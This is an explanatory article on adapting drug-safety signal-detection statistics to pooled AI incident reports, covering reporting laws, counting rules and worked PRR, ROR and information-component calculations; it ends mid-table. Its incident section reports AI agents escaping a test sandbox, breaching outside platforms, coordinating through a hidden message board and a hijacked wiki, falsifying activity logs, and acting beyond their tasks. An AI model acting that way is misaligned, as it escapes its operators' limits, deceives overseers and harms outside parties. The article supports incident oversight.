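# Detecting signals in pooled AI incident reports with disproportionality analysis and hierarchical models

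## What signal detection is for, and what AI incident reports exist

In drug safety, signal detection means that an agency searches reports of suspected side effects for harms that nobody had yet connected with a drug. The reports are spontaneous, which means that a doctor, patient or manufacturer sends one in after someone notices a suspected harm. They don't come from a study that counted every case. Agencies search them with fairly simple statistics. Governments have now begun to collect reports of incidents involving the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, and an analyst with access to these reports could run the same statistics on them, with AI developers in the place of drugs. It is less clear whether the results would mean much, because drug agencies work with millions of reports, while an AI regulator may have a few dozen from a handful of companies.

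### How drug agencies came to screen reports

Modern systems for reporting adverse drug reactions grew out of the harm caused by thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness around 1960. It caused severe limb malformations in thousands of newborns. Manufacturers began to withdraw it only in late 1961, after physicians in Germany and Australia had noticed the pattern among their own patients. At the time, no office collected such suspicions. Britain opened its Yellow Card reporting scheme in 1964, and in 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme that combined national reports in one database.

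For decades, assessors looked for new drug harms in these files by reading the cases as they came in and relying on memory to notice when one resembled earlier ones. This became unworkable as the files grew, and from the late 1990s the WHO programme's centre in Uppsala, the British regulator and the US Food and Drug Administration began to rank pairs of drug and harm by computer. Assessors still read the cases, but used the ranking to decide which to read first.

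The ranking needs only the reports themselves. In a made-up database of one million reports, 1% name a certain drug and 2% name liver injury. If the two were unrelated, about 200 reports would name both. If 600 do, the pair is disproportionate, meaning it appears three times as often as expected from those totals. An agency can calculate this without knowing how many people took the drug, which is a large part of the method's appeal, since agencies often had little besides the reports.

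Screening can find an unexpected pairing of a drug and an injury, which someone then has to explain. A ratio of three does not mean that the drug triples the risk of liver injury, and it cannot show how many patients will suffer one, because the calculation leaves out the number of patients who took the drug and nobody knows how many injuries went unreported. A high ratio does not establish cause either. A diabetes drug will appear with high blood sugar in many reports because the people who take it have diabetes, and a newspaper story about a side effect can prompt a wave of reports of it. Nor does the lack of a high ratio show that a drug is safe.

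A *flag* is a pair whose count passes a statistical threshold, and a computer can produce hundreds overnight. A *signal* is a flag, or some other observation, that human reviewers judge worth investigating as a possible new risk. Many flags never become signals because a reviewer sees at once that the disease explains the pairing or that a dozen reports describe the same patient. A signal can also arise without a flag, for example from one well-documented case of a harm that rarely occurs spontaneously.

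In the AI version, the pair is a developer and a type of event, such as one company and "the model got into an outside computer system". Much the same cautions apply. A developer whose customers mostly write software will file more reports about leaked passwords than one whose customers mostly chat, regardless of whose models are safer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together: how readily people notice and report an incident, how much people use the system, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

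Their own case study illustrates how much counts of entries can differ from counts of harm. They estimated the number of conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They assessed that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because a few entries were composites and one of those drew on an OpenAI statement about its whole user base. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the assessed harm rose at least five-thousandfold.

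### Who must report AI incidents, and to whom

California has the only state law in force. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that members of the public can also report, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for both groups.

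The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
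- a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

Two of the four require an injury or death. The other two depend on "catastrophic risk", a term the Act limits to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027, so neither has produced a filing yet. New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Mengesha and colleagues say the California and New York duties both cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control.

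The EU's AI Act creates two reporting duties, and the reports go into separate pools. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the frontier developers, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't set a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice sets five for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

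Article 73 concerns high-risk AI *systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, and those reports go to national authorities. The European Commission (2025) said that its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55 reports. Its stated aims for Article 73 include detecting risks early, which is close to the purpose of drug screening. The Commission originally expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has since moved the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, an analyst in Brussels who wants reports of frontier incidents has those made under Article 55 and probably little else. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or to publish them.

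*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for disclosure. A day later, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition includes incidents that harm no one outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies also define near misses and offer channels for sharing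 both control incidents and near misses.

This is a much lower threshold than California's, though the practices remain voluntary. Some incidents may also start being reported through a different stream. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate federal rules as equivalent to the state's, including rules under which California receives no reports. If Cal OES did so, the state's pool of reports could shrink without any change in the number of incidents.

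Some databases collect AI incident reports without a legal mandate. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, name the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database as the most prominent. All three invite submissions from the public, filter them and publish the result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that crawls the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them. These sources are open to anyone and cover far more than frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built on news lean towards acute, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harms.

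### How many reports there are

The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. It is much smaller than any drug database, and most of its incidents don't involve the companies that SB 53 or Article 55 covers.

Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. SB 53 reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), which helps explain the lack of a count there. From 1 January 2027 Cal OES must produce an annual report, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Outsiders may then learn how many incidents were reported, but probably not which developer filed which kind. Without that information they cannot calculate disproportionality for a developer, so an analyst inside the agency would have to do it.

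Even the agencies may not have many reports to count. Mission Local quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, as saying at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which suggests that the Commission's own records were incomplete.

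The closest thing to an official figure is a rough one from the California governor's office. Its press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The number of filings about these incidents could be much lower. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems, but no comparable estimate exists for AI.

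### One breach, two answers

The best-known incident of 2026 shows how a legal threshold determines which incidents an analyst sees. In July, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, 700 joined the attack, and some falsified parts of their activity logs.

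Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law's four kinds of critical safety incident make this decision easier to understand. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the categories that require death or injury, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Deception of the developer is the closest fit, given the falsified logs, but Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to events outside an evaluation, and this one began inside a test.

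OpenAI disclosed the same event to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the event was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. The doubt arises because the Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet placed on the market. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers disagree over whether this exemption still applies once a model escapes its test and affects real systems. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released.

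Other incidents occurred the same year. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and passed messages through it for two months, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a security flaw there; OpenAI says it could not confirm the attempt. Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to practise on a copy of a government form had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department website.

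| Incident (2026) | California, SB 53 | EU AI Office | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Below the threshold, according to Cal OES | OpenAI notified it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | Not covered, according to Mission Local | Accounts conflict | Outside researchers |
| RubyGems | No public statement found | No formal report by 18 September | Outside researchers |
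| Visa applications | No public statement found | No public statement found | Anthropic |

Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the incident. OpenAI therefore has one or two publicly known filings in Brussels, and press coverage does not settle which. A discrepancy of one report would be negligible for a drug agency, but in a pool this small it could double the count in a cell of the table.

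If analysts in Sacramento and Brussels each screened their own files for the event "model breaks into an outside system during a test", only the Brussels analyst would find the Hugging Face breach. No statistical method could recover it from the Sacramento files. The Brussels analyst still could not tell whether companies that filed nothing had no such incidents or had not reported them. Euractiv infers from the missing RubyGems report that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. If another developer reads the phrase broadly, it will file more reports and look worse in the counts, even if its models are no more prone to incidents.

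Legal exposure could widen such differences, because a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to report only what it must. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported in November that the state's attorney general had sued over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable". Another Californian office did not require a report of the same attack because it was too minor. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to an engineer. Wei and Heim argue more generally that reporting systems built for learning and those built for accountability tend to need opposite designs, and that systems which manage both are rare.

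A duty to report also covers only the incidents a company has noticed. TNW points out that OpenAI's own monitoring did not catch the wiki takeover. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect this until late September, and the police heard about it in October.

Open databases avoid the legal thresholds, but they can list the same incident more than once. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the Hugging Face breach. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, reports that no customer data was stolen. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four more platforms and reports that data was removed. Both summaries are labelled as AI-generated. An analyst who counted entries would attribute two breaches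 to OpenAI, when there was one, or perhaps five if each platform counts separately.

### An invented pool to work with

There is no public evidence that any regulator runs disproportionality statistics on AI incident filings, but one could be doing so undisclosed, since the filings are confidential and agencies need not announce their methods. Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time, and no validated method for monitoring AI systems after release. EU rules require companies to collect and analyse such data but don't specify how.

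No real pool is open to inspection, so the worked example uses 60 invented reports about frontier AI systems, filed by six fictional developers. The size is a guess at what one regulator might hold if "dozens" of incidents led to filings. Each developer would have an average of ten reports. Sorting them into only five types of event would create 30 developer-event pairs with an average of two reports each, and drug agencies commonly set aside any pair with fewer than three.

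## Setting up the table of counts

The table has a row for each developer and a column for each type of event, and each cell holds the number of reports that name both. Every measure of disproportionality is calculated from these cells and their totals. In a pool of 60 reports, one doubtful decision about how to count a report can add or remove a flag, so the analyst needs to settle the counting rules before filling in the table.

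### One event, one victim or one filing

The Hugging Face breach could count once as an event, once for each platform affected, or once for each notice and update that OpenAI might have sent about it.

Filings are the easiest of these to count and the most misleading. A company that sends a first notice and two updates about one breach would be counted three times, enough to bring a cell up to the usual minimum of three. Conscientious filers would therefore look more dangerous than they are. Drug analysts avoid this problem by removing duplicates first. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, reports removing 3.4 million duplicates from 21.6 million records in the US regulator's database. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori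 and colleagues, 2024) warns that duplicates can inflate one association and mask others. Masking happens because the extra copies also raise the total for that event, which is part of the background for every other developer. Press coverage produces even more copies. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database has 5,499 articles for 1,366 incidents, about four each. The same event may also be reported to several regulators, which creates duplicates when an analyst pools their files.

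Counting the people harmed seems closer to what a regulator cares about, but a single event can then dominate the table. Mengesha and colleagues found that one entry in the AI Incident Database can cover hundreds of harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has one entry for the scandal, and the paper describes a tension between treating it as one umbrella event and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident.

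Counting each report once works better for screening than counting victims. If one of the 60 invented reports concerned 400 victims and the others one each, a count of victims would total 459, and 87% of them would come from one failure. The statistics would wrongly treat those 400 as separate pieces of evidence. The file should still record the number of victims in its own field, because reviewers will want it when they decide what to investigate first.

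The event also needs a definition. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from public databases and counted each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and investigations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued failures of AI agents and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Its rules give a whole campaign one record, so the takeover of the German wiki would count once despite its 18,000 posts. If someone discloses a weakness and attackers later exploit it, the attack gets its own record only when it has a separate source and raises its own question of real harm.

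Repeats are harder to count because it is unclear whether a chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice to two strangers a week apart has caused one incident or two. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this question as unsolved. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed calling the second case a "variant", meaning an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one (*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, 2022). An analyst could count variants separately, as drug agencies count each patient, and then recount with the variants merged. If a flag disappears in the recount, one recurring fault probably produced it.

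### What takes the place of the drug

A drug's composition usually stays the same for years, so an agency can add up a decade of reports about it, but developers replace frontier models within months, often under the same product name. The rows of the table could be developers, model families (successive models under one name), single versions, or deployed products such as a chatbot or a coding tool.

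There is a good case for giving each model version its own row. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired answer in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their estimate is about 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. A single "ChatGPT" row would mix all three rates, and old reports could keep it looking bad after OpenAI had fixed most of the problem. A fault that appears in only one version could also go unnoticed in the developer's total.

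But separate rows for each version would split the few reports among them, and the analyst would have to know which version was running at the time. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date a database listed for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where both dates were known. A developer may well have changed the model in that time, so the listing date is a poor guide to the version.

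When a company builds a product on another company's model, the table needs a rule for whose row an incident goes in. If a small company builds a customer-service agent on a frontier developer's model and the agent leaks data, either company might be responsible. Allmendinger and colleagues attributed incidents to the company that provided or deployed the finished system and left out the supplier of the underlying model. Counting those suppliers as well added 53 incidents to the original 1,901 and hardly changed their results. A regulator of frontier developers needs a different rule because it regulates the model suppliers.

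With 60 reports, one row per developer is probably the only workable layout. Each record should still include the product, version and event date, so that a reviewer investigating a flag can see whether all the reports behind it concern one release.

### How fine the event categories should be

Drug agencies code harms with a shared dictionary, MedDRA, which has more than 80,000 terms according to *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*. The terms are arranged in five levels, and analysts mostly work at the second most detailed, where "hepatitis B" is a typical entry. The agencies' databases are large, but analysts often still have to group similar terms before a signal shows up. A 2012 review, *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, concluded that MedDRA's greater specificity had made signal detection much harder.

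AI has no agreed dictionary of incident types, and existing schemes vary widely. The MIT AI Risk Repository has seven domains and 24 subdomains, while *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes a taxonomy of AI harms with nine categories and 69 subcategories. Legal definitions have fewer categories but are poorly suited to screening. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" lists kinds of damage, so a table based on it would have no separate column for a model breaking out of a test environment.

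The size of the pool limits the choice of layout more than any theory of harm does. The table below shows 60 reports under each of four possible layouts. The last two columns are calculated as if each report were equally likely to fall in any cell.

| Rows | Event categories | Cells | Average reports per cell | Empty cells | Cells with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 developers | 8 | 48 | 1.25 | about 14 | about 6 |
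| 6 developers | 30 | 180 | 0.33 | about 129 | about 1 |
| 20 versions | 8 | 160 | 0.38 | about 110 | about 1 |
| 20 versions | 30 | 600 | 0.10 | about 543 | about 0.1 |

Real reports cluster more than this, so some cells would hold several. But 60 reports can occupy at most 60 cells, so a table of versions against 30 categories would have at least 540 empty ones. Even the coarsest layout averages only 1.25 reports per cell, well below the usual minimum of three.

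Very broad categories cause a different problem, which is that they group unlike harms together. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' securities filings had disclosed the type of harm their AI systems later caused. When harms were sorted into 24 types, the type was undisclosed for 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. With seven domains, that figure fell to 58% for the same incidents, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers now counted as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. In a screening table, a single "security" column for leaked passwords and break-ins could similarly dilute a real excess of break-ins.

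Around eight categories seems a tolerable compromise for the invented pool. Some events will fit more than one category. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved a sandbox escape, an intrusion into an outside system and falsified logs. Drug reports often list several reactions, and each reaction can count in its own column. With so few reports in this pool, it is simpler to give each report one main category, using a written order of precedence, and to record any other categories as secondary codes.

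Defining the same event both narrowly and broadly can also help. *Posterior reversible encephalopathy syndrome across 22 VEGF-pathway inhibitors*, a study of a rare brain condition in patients on certain cancer drugs, used two precise terms for its main result and added three vaguer ones only to check that result.

Coders will disagree whichever categories are used. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it. If two coders differed on one report in ten, six of the 60 reports would change column, enough to move several cells above or below three.

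### Reports with several developers, or none

A report may name two developers, for instance when an attacker used one company's model to plan an intrusion and another's to write the code. The US drug regulator gives each drug in a report a role. *Real-world study on adverse drug reactions of pembrolizumab in endometrial cancer treatment* lists the roles as primary suspect, secondary suspect, concomitant (taken at the same time) and interacting. Analysts often keep only the primary suspects. When a report had more than one primary suspect, the brain-condition study counted the report in full for each of them and left the total number of reports unchanged.

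Allmendinger and colleagues instead divided each incident equally among the companies involved when reporting results by company. This keeps the total correct but produces fractional counts, which fit poorly with methods designed for whole counts. For a small pool, counting a shared report in full for each developer is easier to work with, provided the analyst also repeats the analysis without the shared reports.

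It also helps to record the AI system's role in each incident, because a developer whose model weights were stolen has a different problem from one whose model stole something. Kumar and colleagues judged that the agent itself had acted in 380 of their 487 records, that it was the target in 69, and that a person had acted on its output in 36.

Reports from the public may not name the developer, as developers' own filings do. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown for almost half of reported incidents. These gaps are unlikely to be random. Allmendinger and colleagues found no company named in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents involving malicious actors and misuse, where culprits often have reason to hide which tool they used.

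Leaving such reports out can distort the result badly. In a variant of the invented pool, nine of the 60 reports concern fraud, and five of those nine come from victims who don't know whose model the fraudster used. One developer has ten reports, three of them about fraud. Its expected count is its own total times the fraud total, divided by all reports, or 10 × 9 / 60 = 1.5, so the observed three is twice the expected count. If the analyst deletes the five unknowns, the expected count falls to 10 × 4 / 55 = 0.73 and the ratio rises to 4.1. That is higher than any possible true ratio, which ranges from 2 if none of the five reports belong to this developer to 3.6 if all of them do.

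It is better to keep an "unknown" row, count it in the totals, and calculate the two extremes. Kumar and colleagues did something similar for cases where it was debatable whether the agent had acted. Among the records coded as agent actions, 33% involved realised harm. Reassigning every contested case one way or the other changed that share to as little as 27% or as much as 42%.

A good reporting form would reduce the gaps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that mandatory reports cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the parties affected and the circumstances. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can be incomplete or destroyed, so some information will still be missing.

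### Why the plan comes before the data

Suppose an analyst reads all 60 invented reports and notices three in which a model contacted a public authority without instructions. All three came from one developer, which filed ten of the 60. The codebook had no category for this, so the analyst adds one. Because the developer filed a sixth of all reports, its expected count in the new category is 0.5, and its observed count of three is six times that. Under the original codebook, the three reports belonged to a wider category, "acts outside its task", which held 12 reports. The developer's expected count there is two, so the ratio of observed to expected reports is 1.5.

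The incidents are the same in both tables. A column that contains only one developer's reports always gives that developer the highest possible ratio, here 60 divided by 10, whatever the reports are about. Such columns are easy to invent. If six developers filed ten reports each, there would be 720 different sets of three reports from the same developer, and a reader looking for something in common would find it in many of them. If the category had existed beforehand, the chance of all three reports coming from this developer would have been about 1 in 285, but here it was certain because the analyst defined the category to fit those reports.

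The analyst should still pass the three reports to reviewers, since reading alone can reveal a signal. But the sixfold ratio adds no evidence beyond what the analyst found by reading. The analyst can add the new category to the codebook and test it on reports that arrive later. Drug analysts face the same constraint. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* states that they must identify the terms for a suspected reaction before running the detection algorithm.

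Regulator staff have often read the filings as they came in, so a truly blind plan may be impossible. A colleague who hasn't seen them could write the codebook from the statutes and publicly known incidents, and coders could work with developers' names removed. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* describes another safeguard, the multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report them all. Four two-way choices would give 16 tables: whether to merge repeats, whether to include shared reports, whether to define events narrowly or broadly, and which of two ways to treat unknowns. A flag that appears in 15 of them is less likely to depend on one coding decision than a flag that appears in two. The plan should also specify a correction for testing many pairs at once, which the multiverse analysis doesn't replace.

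The categories will need revision as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Revisions do the least harm when they are made on fixed dates and the old reports are recoded to keep counts comparable.

### Checklist

- Count events, attach later filings to them, and record the number of victims separately.
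- Decide when repeats of one fault count separately, and recount with them merged.
- Use developers as rows, and record the version, product and date of each event.
- Keep to about eight event categories, with definitions and a rule for events that fit several.
- Write a rule for reports that name several developers, and keep an "unknown" row in the totals.
- Have two people code each report, if possible without the developer's name.
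- Date and store the plan, including the measure, the threshold and the alternative tables, before anyone counts.
- Test any category that the reports themselves suggested on later reports only.

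## Calculating the disproportionality measures

Once the table of counts is finished, the analyst can test one cell at a time. In the invented pool, developer A filed 15 of the 60 reports. Eight of the 60 concern unauthorised access, in which a model got into a computer system without permission, and A filed five of them. To judge whether five is unusually many, the analyst collapses the table of six developers and eight event types into two rows and two columns.

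| Invented pool | Unauthorised access | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | a = 5 | b = 10 | 15 |
| Other five developers | c = 3 | d = 42 | 45 |
| Total | 8 | 52 | 60 |

Drug agencies use several measures to summarise such a table. Two of the most common flag A's pair in this table and a third doesn't, because of how they are calculated.

### The two ratios without shrinkage

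The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of A's reports by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (5 / 15) / (3 / 45) = 5.0

A third of developer A's reports concern unauthorised access, compared with one in fifteen of the other developers' reports, so the proportional reporting ratio is 5. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) credits this measure to Evans and colleagues (2001).

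The customary PRR threshold has three parts: at least three reports of the pair, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts lie from those expected if developer and event were unrelated. In a large table with no association, it exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. With N for the total number of reports,

chi-squared = N(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 6.9

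This overstates the evidence when counts are small, so Cutroneo and colleagues give the criterion with Yates's correction, which subtracts N/2 from the difference between ad and bc before squaring it. The corrected value is 4.8, and A's pair still meets the criterion.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR), which Tan and colleagues credit to Rothman and colleagues, compares odds instead of shares. A has five reports of unauthorised access to ten of anything else, and the other developers have three to 42:

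ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = 7.0

For the ROR, analysts usually require at least three reports (some require five) and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. They calculate the interval on the logarithmic scale, where the standard error is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), or 0.81 here. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 1.4 to 34, so the pair meets this criterion too. Some analysts apply the same rule to the PRR, with a standard error of √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)), which gives an interval from 1.35 to 18.5.

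The ROR of 7 is higher than the PRR of 5 only because odds and shares diverge when an event is common, so it is no stronger as evidence. If unauthorised access made up 1% of reports instead of 13%, the two measures would be almost equal.

Both flags depend on a single report. If a second coder moved one of A's five reports to another event type, the corrected chi-squared would fall to 2.6 and the lower end of the ROR's interval to 0.99, so the pair would fail both tests. The largest term under the root in the standard error is 1/c, which is a third because other developers have only three reports of this event type. If they had none, the ROR would have a zero in its denominator and be undefined, even though the pattern would be stronger. Many cells in a small table are empty, so the plan needs a rule for this case. Statisticians often add 0.5 to all four cells.

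### Observed over expected

A third measure, the relative reporting ratio, divides the observed count O by the expected count E. E comes from the row and column totals, as in the earlier examples:

E = 15 × 8 / 60 = 2, so O/E = 5 / 2 = 2.5

This is half the PRR because the two measures compare A's five reports with different baselines. The PRR uses the number of reports A would have at the other developers' rate, which is 15 × 3/45, or 1.0. The expected count of 2 uses the rate across all 60 reports, including A's own. Because A filed most of the reports of unauthorised access, its excess raises its own expected count.

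If s is the developer's share of all reports, the relation between the two measures is

O/E = PRR / (1 + s(PRR − 1))

A drug that accounts for one report in a thousand and has a PRR of 5 has an O/E of 4.98, so drug agencies can ignore the difference. Here, though, A accounts for a quarter of the reports, which halves its O/E and caps it at 60/15, or 4, for any event.

O/E is unstable when the expected count is small. Dame, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions*, compare one report where 0.001 was expected with 100 reports where 0.1 was expected. Both ratios are 1,000, but the first is much more likely to arise by chance.

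### The information component

The information component (IC) deals with that problem through shrinkage, meaning that it moves ratios based on little data towards 1. Bate and colleagues introduced an early form of it in 1998, at the WHO programme's centre in Uppsala. Analysts now mostly use a simpler version by Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, which the manual page R Documentation's *Information component* gives as

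IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

The logarithm is base 2, so an IC of 0 means the count matches expectation, 1 means twice as many reports as expected, and 2 means four times as many. For A's pair, the IC is log₂(5.5 / 2.5), or 1.14.

The two halves follow from a statistical model rather than being an arbitrary fix for small numbers. Suppose the pair has a true ratio λ, so that its count would average λE over many repetitions. The actual count varies around that average according to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Before seeing the count, the analyst assigns λ a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value is. The prior here is a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers, with shape and rate parameters both set to 0.5. Its mean is shape divided by rate, which is 1, so on average the prior assumes no association.

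Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed count. Without the constants, the calculation is:

- prior: λ^(−0.5) × e^(−0.5λ)
- probability of O reports: λ^O × e^(−Eλ)
- product: λ^(O − 0.5) × e^(−(E + 0.5)λ)

The product is another gamma distribution, with shape O + 0.5 and rate E + 0.5. Its mean is (O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5), and the IC is the base-2 logarithm of that mean. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts.

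The shrunk ratio is also a weighted average of the raw ratio and 1, with weight E / (E + 0.5) on the raw ratio. With E equal to 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so A's ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.2. Ratios move much further toward 1 when the expected count is tiny. In an example from Tan and colleagues, one report where 0.01 was expected gives a raw ratio of 100 and a shrunk ratio of 2.9. A study of drug interactions, *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, explains that 0.5 provides enough shrinkage to keep one or two reports from standing out.

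Analysts don't flag a pair because its IC is positive. They use IC025, the lower end of its 95% credible interval, and flag the pair if IC025 is above zero. Given the model and its prior, the true value has a 97.5% probability of lying above IC025. The exact calculation takes the 2.5% point of the gamma distribution with shape 5.5 and rate 2.5, which is 0.76, and its logarithm is −0.39. Norén and colleagues also proposed an approximation that needs no statistical software:

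IC025 ≈ IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For A's pair, this is 1.14 − 1.41 − 0.16, or about −0.42 using unrounded values. The IC does not flag the pair by either calculation.

Oracle's *Information Component computations*, part of the manual for a commercial screening program, notes that the approximation is slightly too low for small counts. This hardly matters in a large database, but if A had filed six of the eight reports instead of five, the exact IC025 would be 0.003 and the approximate one −0.04, so the choice of formula would determine whether the pair was flagged. The written plan should specify which formula the analyst will use.

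The prior also imposes a minimum count. A pair with one or two reports cannot have an IC025 above zero, and a pair with three can only if its expected count is below about 0.34. Three reports from A are never enough, because any event with three or more reports gives A an expected count of at least 0.75.

### Why the IC does not flag the pair

The table below gives the results as ratios on one scale, with exact limits for the last three rows. A lower limit above 1 for a ratio is equivalent to an IC025 above zero.

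| Calculation for A's pair | Ratio | Lower 95% limit | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 5.0 | 1.35 | Yes |
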